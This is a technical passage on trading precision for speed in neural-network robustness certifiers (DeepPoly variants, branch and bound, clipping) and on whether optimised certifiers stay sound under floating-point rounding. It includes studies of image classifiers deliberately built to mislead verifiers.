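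A program can still skip the zero weights, which reduces a step from 125 million multiplications to 12.5 million, but this requires a sparse routine, which does fewer multiplications per second than a dense one. Removing whole neurons is more useful for verification. If a network loses half the neurons in every layer, its matrices are half as wide and half as high, and a dense product takes an eighth of the multiplications. In both cases, the proof applies to the pruned network, not the original.

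### Chordal sparsity

Some verifiers use semidefinite programming, which can give tighter bounds than the relaxations in DeepPoly but takes much longer. They search for a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and satisfies certain linear conditions. The matrix has a row and a column for every neuron, so a network with six layers of 500 neurons needs a 3,000 × 3,000 matrix.

If each condition involves only neighbouring layers, the non-zero entries lie in overlapping blocks, one for each pair of neighbouring layers. This pattern is chordal: in the graph that connects neurons with a non-zero entry between them, every cycle of four or more neurons has an edge between two neurons that are not consecutive in the cycle. By a theorem of linear algebra, a matrix with a chordal pattern has no negative eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices, one for each block, that also have no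 negative eigenvalues. The verifier can therefore replace the 3,000 × 3,000 constraint with five constraints of 1,000 × 1,000 without losing precision. The time to calculate eigenvalues grows with the cube of the matrix's width, so this reduces the work by a factor of 27/5, or 5.4. With 20 layers, the factor is about 53.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) gives ordinary bound propagation some of the tightness of semidefinite programming. It limits the combined size of the changes to a layer's neurons, in addition to the separate limits for each neuron. It still computes the bounds by backsubstitution, so the verifier never has to build the large matrix that semidefinite programming requires.

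## Saving time by giving up precision

Rewriting and sparse storage make a certifier faster without changing its bounds. A certifier can also save time by computing looser bounds. The analysis can still be sound, because widening an interval that contains every actual output doesn't exclude any of them. But it may fail to prove properties that the original analysis proved. On the small network from the first section, for example, DeepPoly proves that y is below 3.5 but IBP does not.

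### Stopping backsubstitution early

The simplest way to make DeepPoly cheaper is to stop backsubstitution after p layers and insert the numerical limits of whichever neurons the expression then contains. Singh and colleagues call this family DeepPolyₚ. Each member is sound because the limits it inserts are already proven. On the small network, counting the ReLU and affine layers separately, the upper bound on y develops as follows:

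- p = 0: y ≤ r₁ + r₂ ≤ 4
- p = 1: y ≤ ½z₁ + ½z₂ + 2 ≤ 4
- p = 2: y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

In this example, all of the tightening comes from the second step. An extra step can also loosen a bound. If z lies in [−1, 2], DeepPoly uses the lower line r ≥ z for r = ReLU(z). Following that line back gives r ≥ −1, which is looser than the bound r ≥ 0 that the certifier already had. Keeping the best bound from any step avoids this loss.

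For six layers of 500 neurons, full backsubstitution takes 30 matrix products. Going back through at most two affine layers takes 18, and going back through one takes 10. With a limit of p affine layers in a network of L layers, the number of products grows with p·L instead of L², so the limit saves the most time in deep networks.

Singh and colleagues ran DeepPolyₚ at every depth on 32 image classifiers. The smallest p that reached the final precision ranged from 0 to the full depth of the network. Where precision levelled off early, stopping there made the analysis up to 139 times as fast without losing any proofs. A speedup that large probably comes from a network that needs little or no backsubstitution, since going back one layer instead of all the way saves only a factor of three in the six-layer example.

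A user can't tell in advance where to stop. In the six networks that the paper discusses in detail, precision generally kept rising with p after standard training, but levelled off after adversarial training. Across all 32 networks, the training method did not predict where to stop. The practical solution is to try several depths on a sample of images, which takes time and may miss an image that needs more steps. The right depth may also change with the size of the perturbation, because larger input regions leave more ReLUs unstable. GPUPoly avoids the choice by stopping separately for each neuron, once it has determined whether that neuron's ReLU is on or off.

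### Reusing expressions and mixing domains

DeepPoly starts a new backward pass for every layer it bounds. ReuseCert stores the expressions from earlier passes and inserts them when it reaches a later layer, which avoids most of the repeated substitutions. It was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32 networks, but its mean precision was 53%, compared with DeepPoly's 74%.

The stored expressions are less precise because they have already replaced each ReLU with a line. Suppose h = ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1], and the certifier uses the bounds 0 ≤ h ≤ ½x + ½. Two class scores are h + 1 and h. Backsubstituting their difference cancels h and gives exactly 1. With stored expressions, the first score is at least 1 and the second is at most ½x + ½, so the difference is at least ½ − ½x. This bound falls to 0 at x = 1, so it doesn't prove that the first score is higher.

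ZID combines three domains: zonotopes up to layer 4, intervals in the middle of the network, and DeepPoly for the last layer. This order saves time because zonotopes are fastest in the early layers, before unstable ReLUs have added many noise symbols, and DeepPoly's backsubstitution from the last layer involves only a few rows. ZID's mean precision was 51%. It was more precise than IBP on 22 of the 32 networks, faster than the zonotope certifier DeepZ on 28, and faster than DeepPoly on all 32. In a separate set of runs with ten images per batch, it crashed on a residual network.

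The last column below gives the time from those runs for CIFAR-10 ConvBig, a convolutional network that its developers trained to be easy to certify.

| Certifier | Mean precision | Networks on which it was at least as fast as DeepPoly | Time on CIFAR-10 ConvBig |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 23% | 32 | 0.12 s |
| ZID | 51% | 32 | 1.55 s |
| ReuseCert | 53% | 24 | 25.2 s |
| DeepPoly | 74% | – | 52.1 s |
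| SkipPoly | 74% | 16 | 92.1 s |
| PolyZono | 74% | 0 | 105 s |

ZID seems to offer a better tradeoff between precision and speed than ReuseCert on large networks. It loses two more percentage points of mean precision, but takes about a sixteenth of the time on ConvBig.

Because every certifier in the table is sound, a user can recover the lost proofs by running a faster certifier first and then DeepPoly only on the images it fails to prove. If the faster certifier takes time t per image and proves a share s of the images, and DeepPoly takes time T per image, the average time per image is t + (1 − s)T. This is less than T whenever s is greater than t/T. For ZID on ConvBig, t/T is about 3%, so running ZID first saves time if it proves more than about 3% of the images.

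### SkipPoly and PolyZono

SkipPoly changes DeepPoly's specification without loosening its bounds. It writes the lines for each ReLU in terms of neurons two layers back instead of one. On the small network, the upper line for r₁ becomes ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1 instead of ½z₁ + 1, and the upper line for r₂ becomes ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 in one step, the same bound as before.

The certifier can skip the affine layer by substituting its expressions early, which loses no precision because the lower and upper expressions are identical. In exact arithmetic, SkipPoly therefore gives the same bounds as DeepPoly, and in the experiments it had the same precision on all 32 networks. ReuseCert also skips over ReLUs, where the lower and upper expressions differ, so it can lose precision.

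It was at least as fast as DeepPoly on only 16 of them. In the runs with ten images per batch, it was faster on 20 and slower on 12. Of those 12, 11 were convolutional or residual networks. On ConvSuper, a large MNIST network, it exceeded the 200-second limit, while DeepPoly finished in 69.6 seconds.

The likely reason is that SkipPoly saves steps but makes the tables of bounds less compact. DeepPoly stores the ReLU slopes as a diagonal for each image and one copy of each convolutional filter for the whole batch. SkipPoly multiplies the two together in advance. These products differ between neurons and images, so the program can no longer store one shared copy of each filter. For fully connected layers, the extra storage is smaller relative to the matrix products that follow. This would also explain why ReuseCert was slower than DeepPoly on four CIFAR-10 convolutional networks in the same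 runs.

PolyZono keeps both a zonotope and polyhedral bounds for every neuron and uses the tighter numerical limits. It had exactly the same precision as DeepPoly and was slower on every network, although it could in principle prove more because neither domain contains the other. It took 105 seconds on ConvBig, the sum of the times for DeepZ (52.9) and DeepPoly (52.1).

### When looser bounds make a search slower

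Branch and bound runs the certifier on every subproblem, so the total time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time for each. A certifier that is k times as fast but gives looser bounds saves time only if the number of subproblems grows by less than a factor of k. Each extra split on every branch about doubles the number of subproblems, so three extra splits multiply it by about eight.

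In the small network, DeepPoly proves that y is below 3.5 in one pass. IBP gives an upper limit of 4, so the verifier has to split the input range. If it splits x₂ at zero, IBP gives an upper limit of 3 in both halves, and the proof takes three passes in total. If it splits x₁ first, one half still has a limit of 4 and needs another split, for a total of five passes. IBP is therefore faster here only if its pass takes less than a third of the time of a DeepPoly pass, or less than a fifth if the verifier splits x₁ first.

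Reducing the number of subproblems can save time on its own. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a search method that visits fewer subproblems and reports that it cut average verification time by 17% to 30% on five networks.

Splitting on a ReLU also may not tighten the bounds much. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that ordinary bound propagation treats neurons separately and doesn't pass on the condition that the split imposes. β-CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN's search, adds this condition to the calculation. In the branch where z ≥ 0, it subtracts βz, for some β ≥ 0, from the quantity being bounded from below. Since βz is never negative in this branch, subtracting it cannot raise the minimum, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The verifier adjusts β to make that bound as tight as possible.

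### Measurements of the trade-off

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest measurements of this trade-off. Verifiers usually compute the bounds on hidden neurons once, before the search, and then tighten only the output bounds. Loose hidden bounds weaken the ReLU relaxations in every subproblem, so the search has to go deeper. But recomputing the hidden bounds for each subproblem can take far too long. For one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing them took about 10 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for evaluating the stored expressions over a smaller input region.

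Clip-and-Verify obtains that smaller region from bounds the verifier has already computed. Suppose the goal is to prove that y is below 2.5 on the small network. DeepPoly gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which already proves the property wherever x₁ is below 0.5. Only the inputs with x₁ in [0.5, 1] remain, a quarter of the original square. On this region z₁ and z₂ lie in [−0.5, 2], so the upper lines of the ReLUs have slope 0.8, and a second DeepPoly pass gives

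y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

That completes the proof without a split.

Relaxed clipping always keeps the remaining region as a box. Complete clipping uses the exact constraints to tighten the bounds on individual hidden neurons, which is more precise but takes longer. Zhou and colleagues compared both with α,β-CROWN without clipping on three competition benchmarks: ACAS Xu, LSNC (neural-network controllers) and NN4Sys (networks used inside computer systems).

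| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million subproblems, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million subproblems, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million subproblems, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems but was fastest only on LSNC. There it took about 15 times as long per subproblem as relaxed clipping, but left only about a seventeenth as many. On NN4Sys it took three times as long per subproblem and left only a fifth fewer, so the total time more than doubled. All three versions proved the same number of properties, except that both kinds of clipping proved one more on ACAS Xu. The times without clipping may come from the competition's own machines, so the comparison between the two clipping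 versions is more reliable.

Tighter bounds helped most on the hardest problems. For a stability property of a simulated quadrotor drone, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. On a larger version of the problem, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

The bounds computed before the search involve a similar trade-off. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) tested three ways of computing them in the verifier Marabou, with DeepPoly used for the rest of the search in all three versions. The tighter versions add constraints on several neurons at once. On the small network, one such constraint would be r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2, which gives the true maximum, while separate lines for r₁ and r₂ do not. The number of these constraints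 grows quickly with group size, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

The test consisted of 344 robustness questions about small MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours each.

| Bounds before the search | Questions settled | Mean time for settled questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| DeepPoly with joint constraints on a few selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
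| DeepPoly with joint constraints on nearly all unstable neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The middle option settled the most questions overall. The mean times cover different sets of questions, so they don't measure how much faster one version is on the same problem. Plain DeepPoly was faster on several dozen easy questions, because the search was already short and the extra constraints only added work. The option that needs the most computation did best on one network, which uses multiplication and softmax as well as ReLU. It settled all 36 questions there, while the middle option settled 29 and DeepPoly 10.

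Sometimes bounds are so loose that a search cannot make up for them in any practical amount of time. *SDP-CROWN* tests a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons against perturbations of limited ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Ordinary bound propagation encloses this ball of inputs in a box. With n inputs, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image.

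Without a search, α-CROWN proved 2.5% of the images robust. β-CROWN added a search and proved 5%. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduced BICCOS, which also uses each solved subproblem to rule out combinations of ReLU states elsewhere in the search. BICCOS proved 6%. The slowest of these three methods took 289 seconds per image. SDP-CROWN, which computes tighter bounds, proved 63.5% without a search, in 73 seconds per image. A simple method that multiplies the limits on how much each layer can amplify a change proved 47.5% in negligible time.

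Singh and colleagues ran their certifiers without a search, so their timings don't show whether ZID or ReuseCert would make branch and bound faster. The time ZID saves on each pass would help only if its looser bounds did not create too many extra subproblems.

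## Whether an optimised certifier is still sound

An optimised certifier is useful only if its proofs still hold. For Neuton, the argument that they do has five premises:

- The ConstraintFlow specification is sound.
- The tensor program computes the same values as the specification.
- Each rewrite rule preserves the result.
- The sparse operations give the same results as dense ones.
- The generated Python code and the libraries it calls carry out these operations correctly.

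If all five hold, the optimised program computes exactly the bounds of a sound specification. However, the proofs behind this chain are about real numbers, and computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision.

### Checking the specification

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* introduces ProveSound, a tool that checks ConstraintFlow specifications. It turns each rule into a query for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints. The query describes a case in which the rule fails, so the rule is sound if the solver shows that no such case exists.

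For the upper line in DeepPoly's ReLU rule, such a query would search for numbers with l < 0 < u, l ≤ n ≤ u and max(0, n) > u(n − l)/(u − l), but none exist. If the designer had forgotten the constant term and written un/(u − l), the solver could return l = −2, u = 2 and n = 2, where the ReLU outputs 2 but the supposed upper bound is 1.

A rule also has to be sound for networks of every shape. Describing a general network of 10,000 neurons directly would take about 100 million edges, which is too many for an SMT solver. ProveSound instead uses a symbolic network, a small structure that represents every part of a network to which a rule could apply. For backsubstitution, the DeepPoly specification attaches the condition e ≤ n to the loop, where e is the current lower expression for neuron n. If the condition holds at the start and each substitution preserves it, it holds for any number of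 layers.

The procedure is bounded, so its proofs hold only up to some size limit, though the paper reports results for any number of layers with millions of learned parameters each. ProveSound also checks only the mathematics. It cannot check the code of libraries such as ERAN and auto_LiRPA, which are large programs in general-purpose languages. SkipPoly and ZID are newer than ProveSound, so establishing their soundness also requires someone to check their specifications.

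### From the specification to the running program

Singh and colleagues prove that running the tensor program once gives every neuron in the layer the value that the specification would give it. The proof first shows that constants and variables have the right values, then that each larger expression has the right value if its parts do.

The proof includes the condition described earlier, that a rule inside `map` must return zero for a zero coefficient, but the theorem does not. A specification can break this condition and still be well-typed and sound. Suppose a user subtracts 10⁻⁶ from every term of a lower bound to allow for rounding. The tensor program also subtracts it for every absent neuron, so its bound is looser than the one in the specification. That bound is still sound, but another rule that breaks the condition could produce an unsound one. The user can avoid the problem by moving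 the allowance inside the multiplication, as in c · (l − 10⁻⁶) for positive c and c · (u + 10⁻⁶) for negative c.

The proof that rules R1 to R4 preserve the result doesn't cover the general compiler passes, such as common-subexpression elimination. These passes are well understood, but their implementation can still contain bugs.

The theorem about code generation assumes that every library call computes the operation it stands for. For the sparse operations, Singh and colleagues prove that the g-BCSR method gives the same tensor as the dense calculation. That proof doesn't rule out mistakes in the Python code, such as an error in finding overlapping blocks. Nobody has formally verified that code, so users have to trust it, as well as PyTorch and the numerical libraries beneath it.

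Hand-written certifiers need at least as much trust, because they have no comparable proof connecting the mathematics to the tensor operations. Testing can check some of what remains unproven. A developer can compare the bounds with and without each optimisation, and run the network on random permitted inputs to check that every neuron stays within its bounds. The comparison would expose many compiler bugs but not an unsound specification, because both versions would contain the same error.

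### Infinite bounds and undefined results

The theorems don't cover the infinite limits that a certifier stores for neurons it has not bounded yet. Singh and colleagues define the numbers in a specification, and the background value of a sparse tensor, as real numbers, which exclude infinity.

R2 can fail when a neuron's limits are infinite, because it multiplies the unwanted branch by zero, and zero times infinity is "not a number" (NaN) in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose a term has coefficient 2 and its neuron has the limits 1 and +∞. The conditional gives 2 · 1 = 2 for the lower bound. After R2, the program computes 1 · 2 + 0 · ∞, which is NaN. The simplified version, max(2, 0) · 1 + min(2, 0) · ∞, is also NaN. R2's condition doesn't prevent this, because it excludes divisions but not infinite values.

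A dense program can run into this even without R2, because it multiplies each absent neuron's zero coefficient by that neuron's infinite limit. The sparse format can avoid it, because g-BCSR drops products with a zero background in entry-by-entry multiplication. The result is then correctly 0, but the sparse and dense versions can therefore differ in floating point, even though they are equal for real numbers.

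Neuton's version of DeepPoly proves most properties in the experiments, so the code evidently avoids NaN in ordinary use. It is unknown how it does so, or whether every certifier a user might write has the same protection.

Division can also produce NaN. The DeepPoly specification in the ProveSound paper uses the relaxation whenever l > 0 and u < 0 are both false. This includes a neuron with l = u = 0, for which the slope u/(u − l) is 0/0. Such a neuron can occur in a pruned network if all its incoming weights and its bias are zero. A compiled version needs a guard for this case.

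Whether NaN leads to a false proof depends on how the program handles it. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a program that reports a proof only if the lower bound is above zero will return "unknown", while one that reports a proof unless the bound is at or below zero will return "proved". Some maximum functions also ignore NaN and return their other argument, which can turn an undefined bound into an ordinary-looking number.

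### Rounding inside the certifier

Even when every value is finite, the order of additions can change a computed sum. Near 10⁸, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ evaluates to 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 evaluates to 1. The exact sum is 1, so 0 would be an unsound upper bound.

Neuton's optimisations differ in whether they can cause such changes:

| Optimisation | Effect on finite floating-point results |
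|---|---|
| R1, matrix product | Can change the order of the sum, and can round once where the original rounded twice |
| R2, conditional to multiplication | None |
| Separate sums for lower and upper bounds, after R2 | Changes the order of the sum |
| R3 and R4, max and min | None |
| Skipping zeros | None by itself, but grouping entries into blocks can change the order |
| Computing a repeated expression once | None |

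Switching off the optimisations wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the literal translation also rounds. Hand-optimised formulas have the same weakness. For example, if a program converts the interval [−1, 10⁸] to a midpoint and a radius in 32-bit arithmetic, both round to 5 · 10⁷. Converting back gives [0, 10⁸], which no longer contains −1.

The standard solution is directed rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For the sum above, the first order then gives [0, 8] and the second gives [1, 1], both of which contain the exact answer, 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that the interval contains the exact answer for any order of addition. With directed rounding, a compiler can therefore reorder sums without making the bounds unsound for the real-valued network, though it may make them wider.

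Directed rounding takes more computation. In GPUPoly, multiplying two intervals takes four ordinary multiplications, plus comparisons to find the smallest and largest product. Multiplying an interval by a single weight takes two multiplications. Müller and colleagues also note that interval arithmetic prevents them from using existing matrix libraries. That would be a serious drawback for Neuton, because R1 saves time by using such a library.

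A cheaper approach is to use the ordinary matrix routine and then widen the result by a bound on its error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard bound of this kind. If a program adds n products aᵢbᵢ in any order, and nothing overflows or becomes too small to represent normally, the error is at most

γₙ · Σ |aᵢ||bᵢ|, with γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

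Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For n = 500, γₙ is about 0.00003. A certifier could compute C · W and |C| · |W| with the fast routine and use the second product to widen the first. This roughly doubles the number of multiplications but keeps the benefit of R1.

Murray shows how much time error bounds can save compared with exact arithmetic. The method needs an upper limit on how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. For a CIFAR-10 network, computing these limits with exact fractions took tens of hours. Doing most of the computation in 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the error took 19.5 seconds, and the two sets of limits agreed to about ten digits.

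Few tools take these precautions. GPUPoly rounds outwards, and Murray says PyRAT also uses rounded interval arithmetic. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues, however, say that CROWN-family methods correctly bound the real-valued network despite rounding. Murray's description fits PyTorch implementations better, because PyTorch's ordinary operations round to the nearest number. Neuton also passes dense operations to PyTorch, so its equivalence theorems don't make its computed bounds sound in floating point.

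### Rounding inside the network

Directed rounding keeps a proof about the real-valued network sound, but the deployed network also rounds. For example, suppose a network computes h = x + 10⁸ and then y = h − 10⁸, for x in [0.5, 1]. Backsubstitution cancels the constants and proves that y lies in [0.5, 1], but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the network outputs 0 for every x in that range. Interval propagation with directed rounding gives [0, 8], which contains the actual output. Backsubstitution is the more precise analysis, but it fails here because it cancels terms that the network rounds separately.

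Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding can invalidate real proofs. They found inputs that demonstrated that two verifiers were unsound.

Murray tested a certifier that should be much harder to exploit. Its implementation is formally verified and computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. It uses a Lipschitz constant K instead of abstract interpretation. K limits how fast the margin, the correct class's score minus another class's score, can change with the input. The certifier declares an image robust to changes of size ε if the margin is greater than Kε for every other class. K is usually an overestimate, so this condition is usually stricter than necessary, which might compensate for the network's rounding errors.

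A certifier can declare an input robust when it is not. Murray looked for certified inputs very close to the boundary between two classes and collected 30 counterexamples for each of three 32-bit image classifiers. In each one, the certifier had declared an input robust, but the network classified a permitted neighbour differently. The changes to the input were between about 4 · 10⁻⁸ and 2 · 10⁻⁶, while the usual values of ε for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3. The same search also found counterexamples for 64-bit networks, with changes of at most 5 · 10⁻¹⁵.

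Szász and colleagues studied networks deliberately designed to mislead a verifier. They modified an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of addition. The modified networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in most settings, but 0.11% when the hidden behaviour was active. For one network running in PyTorch on a GPU, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 was enough to switch between the two behaviours.

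Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier set-ups, including DeepPoly, DeepZ and several versions of β-CROWN, on the modified networks. All ten missed the hidden behaviour in the network that responded to precision. They also all missed it in the hardest of the three networks that responded to the order of addition, although none of the eight environments tested triggered the behaviour in that network. All ten handled the easiest order-sensitive network correctly, and four handled the middle one, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck.

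Directed rounding does not solve this problem, because the certifier and the network may add in different orders. In the earlier example, a certifier that computes (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gets the interval [1, 1], while a network that adds in the other order outputs 0. To cover every order, the certifier would need the smallest and largest results that any order can produce. Sorting the numbers doesn't reliably find these results, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

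Müller and colleagues claim that GPUPoly covers every rounding mode and order of operations. According to Murray, GPUPoly moves the bounds of each product outwards by one unit in the last digit, but relies on directed rounding alone to cover errors in the additions. This doesn't seem to be enough for every order. One example is the sum of a thousand ones, 10⁸ and −10⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. A certifier that adds the ones first and widens the products in this way gets an interval of about 976 to 1,024. A network that starts with 10⁸, then adds the ones and finally −10⁸, loses every 1 to rounding and outputs 0, which is outside that interval.

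Szász and colleagues conclude that a practical guarantee needs strong assumptions about where the network will run. If the network's precision, rounding and order of addition are fixed, interval propagation can follow the same order and produce sound bounds. A compiler that reorders the certifier's sums would make the two orders differ. Backsubstitution doesn't follow the network's own calculation even without such reordering, because it combines layers algebraically.

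### Whether the errors are small enough to ignore

Developers who ignore rounding can argue that the errors are tiny compared with typical margins. Murray's results support this for ordinary networks. The search found no counterexample on any of the three original networks when it used test images and the usual values of ε. It could have missed some, but most certified images pass the check by a margin far larger than 32-bit rounding errors could erase.

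This reply is weaker in several situations, such as when the network comes from an untrusted source. Murray modified the three networks by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors, so a certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish the modified networks from the originals. The modified MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images at the usual ε, and the search refuted 24 of those approvals. The search refuted 204 approvals (2.5%) for the modified Fashion MNIST network and 370 (7.9%) for the modified CIFAR-10 network.

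Low precision can also make the error bound useless. For 16-bit numbers, the unit roundoff u is 2⁻¹¹, so a sum of n = 3,072 products has n · u = 1.5. Murray's method, described below, certified nothing at 16 bits, and neither did a version of GPUPoly adapted to that precision.

Branch and bound may also be more vulnerable to error than a single pass. It accepts a subproblem as soon as the lower bound passes zero, which can leave almost no room for error, and the final proof depends on every subproblem. Requiring each bound to exceed a small positive threshold would help, but the proof is rigorous only if the threshold is at least as large as the possible error.

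Murray's method calculates such a threshold. It tracks the largest possible rounding error from layer to layer and checks that no value overflows. It then requires the margin to exceed Kε plus two error terms, one for the original input and one covering all other permitted inputs. Also running the network on the original input in 64-bit arithmetic gives measurements that reduce both terms. The table compares this method with GPUPoly by the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and each method proves robust.

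| Network | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, partial 32-bit allowance | GPUPoly, entirely in 32-bit | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% | 95.40% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% | 79.54% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% | 35.95% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% | 75.37% | 75.01% |
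| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% | 71.25% | 70.06% |

GPUPoly's normal 64-bit analysis gives the results in the first column, so directed rounding loses no precision there. But that analysis covers a network that runs in 64-bit arithmetic, whereas these networks run in 32-bit arithmetic. For the second column, Murray kept the 64-bit analysis and widened each product by the error of a 32-bit multiplication. This analysis still leaves out most of the error from 32-bit additions, so a fully sound version could prove even less. In the third column, the analysis itself runs in 32-bit arithmetic, and its intervals become so wide that it proves almost nothing on four of the five networks.

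The comparison favours Murray's method because all five networks were trained with Lipschitz certification in mind, but it also favours GPUPoly, which had to cover a smaller set of inputs. The losses within each method are more informative. GPUPoly widens the intervals at every product, and the widening grows with each step of backsubstitution. Murray's method keeps the rounding error separate and subtracts it once at the end.

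Even so, the separate error term made the method lose about a quarter of its proofs on CIFAR-10, and more than half without the 64-bit measurements. CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the permitted change, and rounding errors grow with the size of the values. Network size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and lost almost nothing.

A certifier such as DeepPoly could use the same approach. If it proves that the margin in real arithmetic is at least B for every permitted input, and rounding changes the margin by at most E, then the running network's margin is at least B − E. The certifier would still need directed rounding or an error bound for its own calculation of B. It could then use rewritten and sparse operations without following the network's order of addition, because Murray's error bound covers every order. The main obstacle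 is the size of E, which grows with the product of the layers' stretching limits. Training for Lipschitz certification keeps that product small, but in an ordinary deep network E could easily exceed B.
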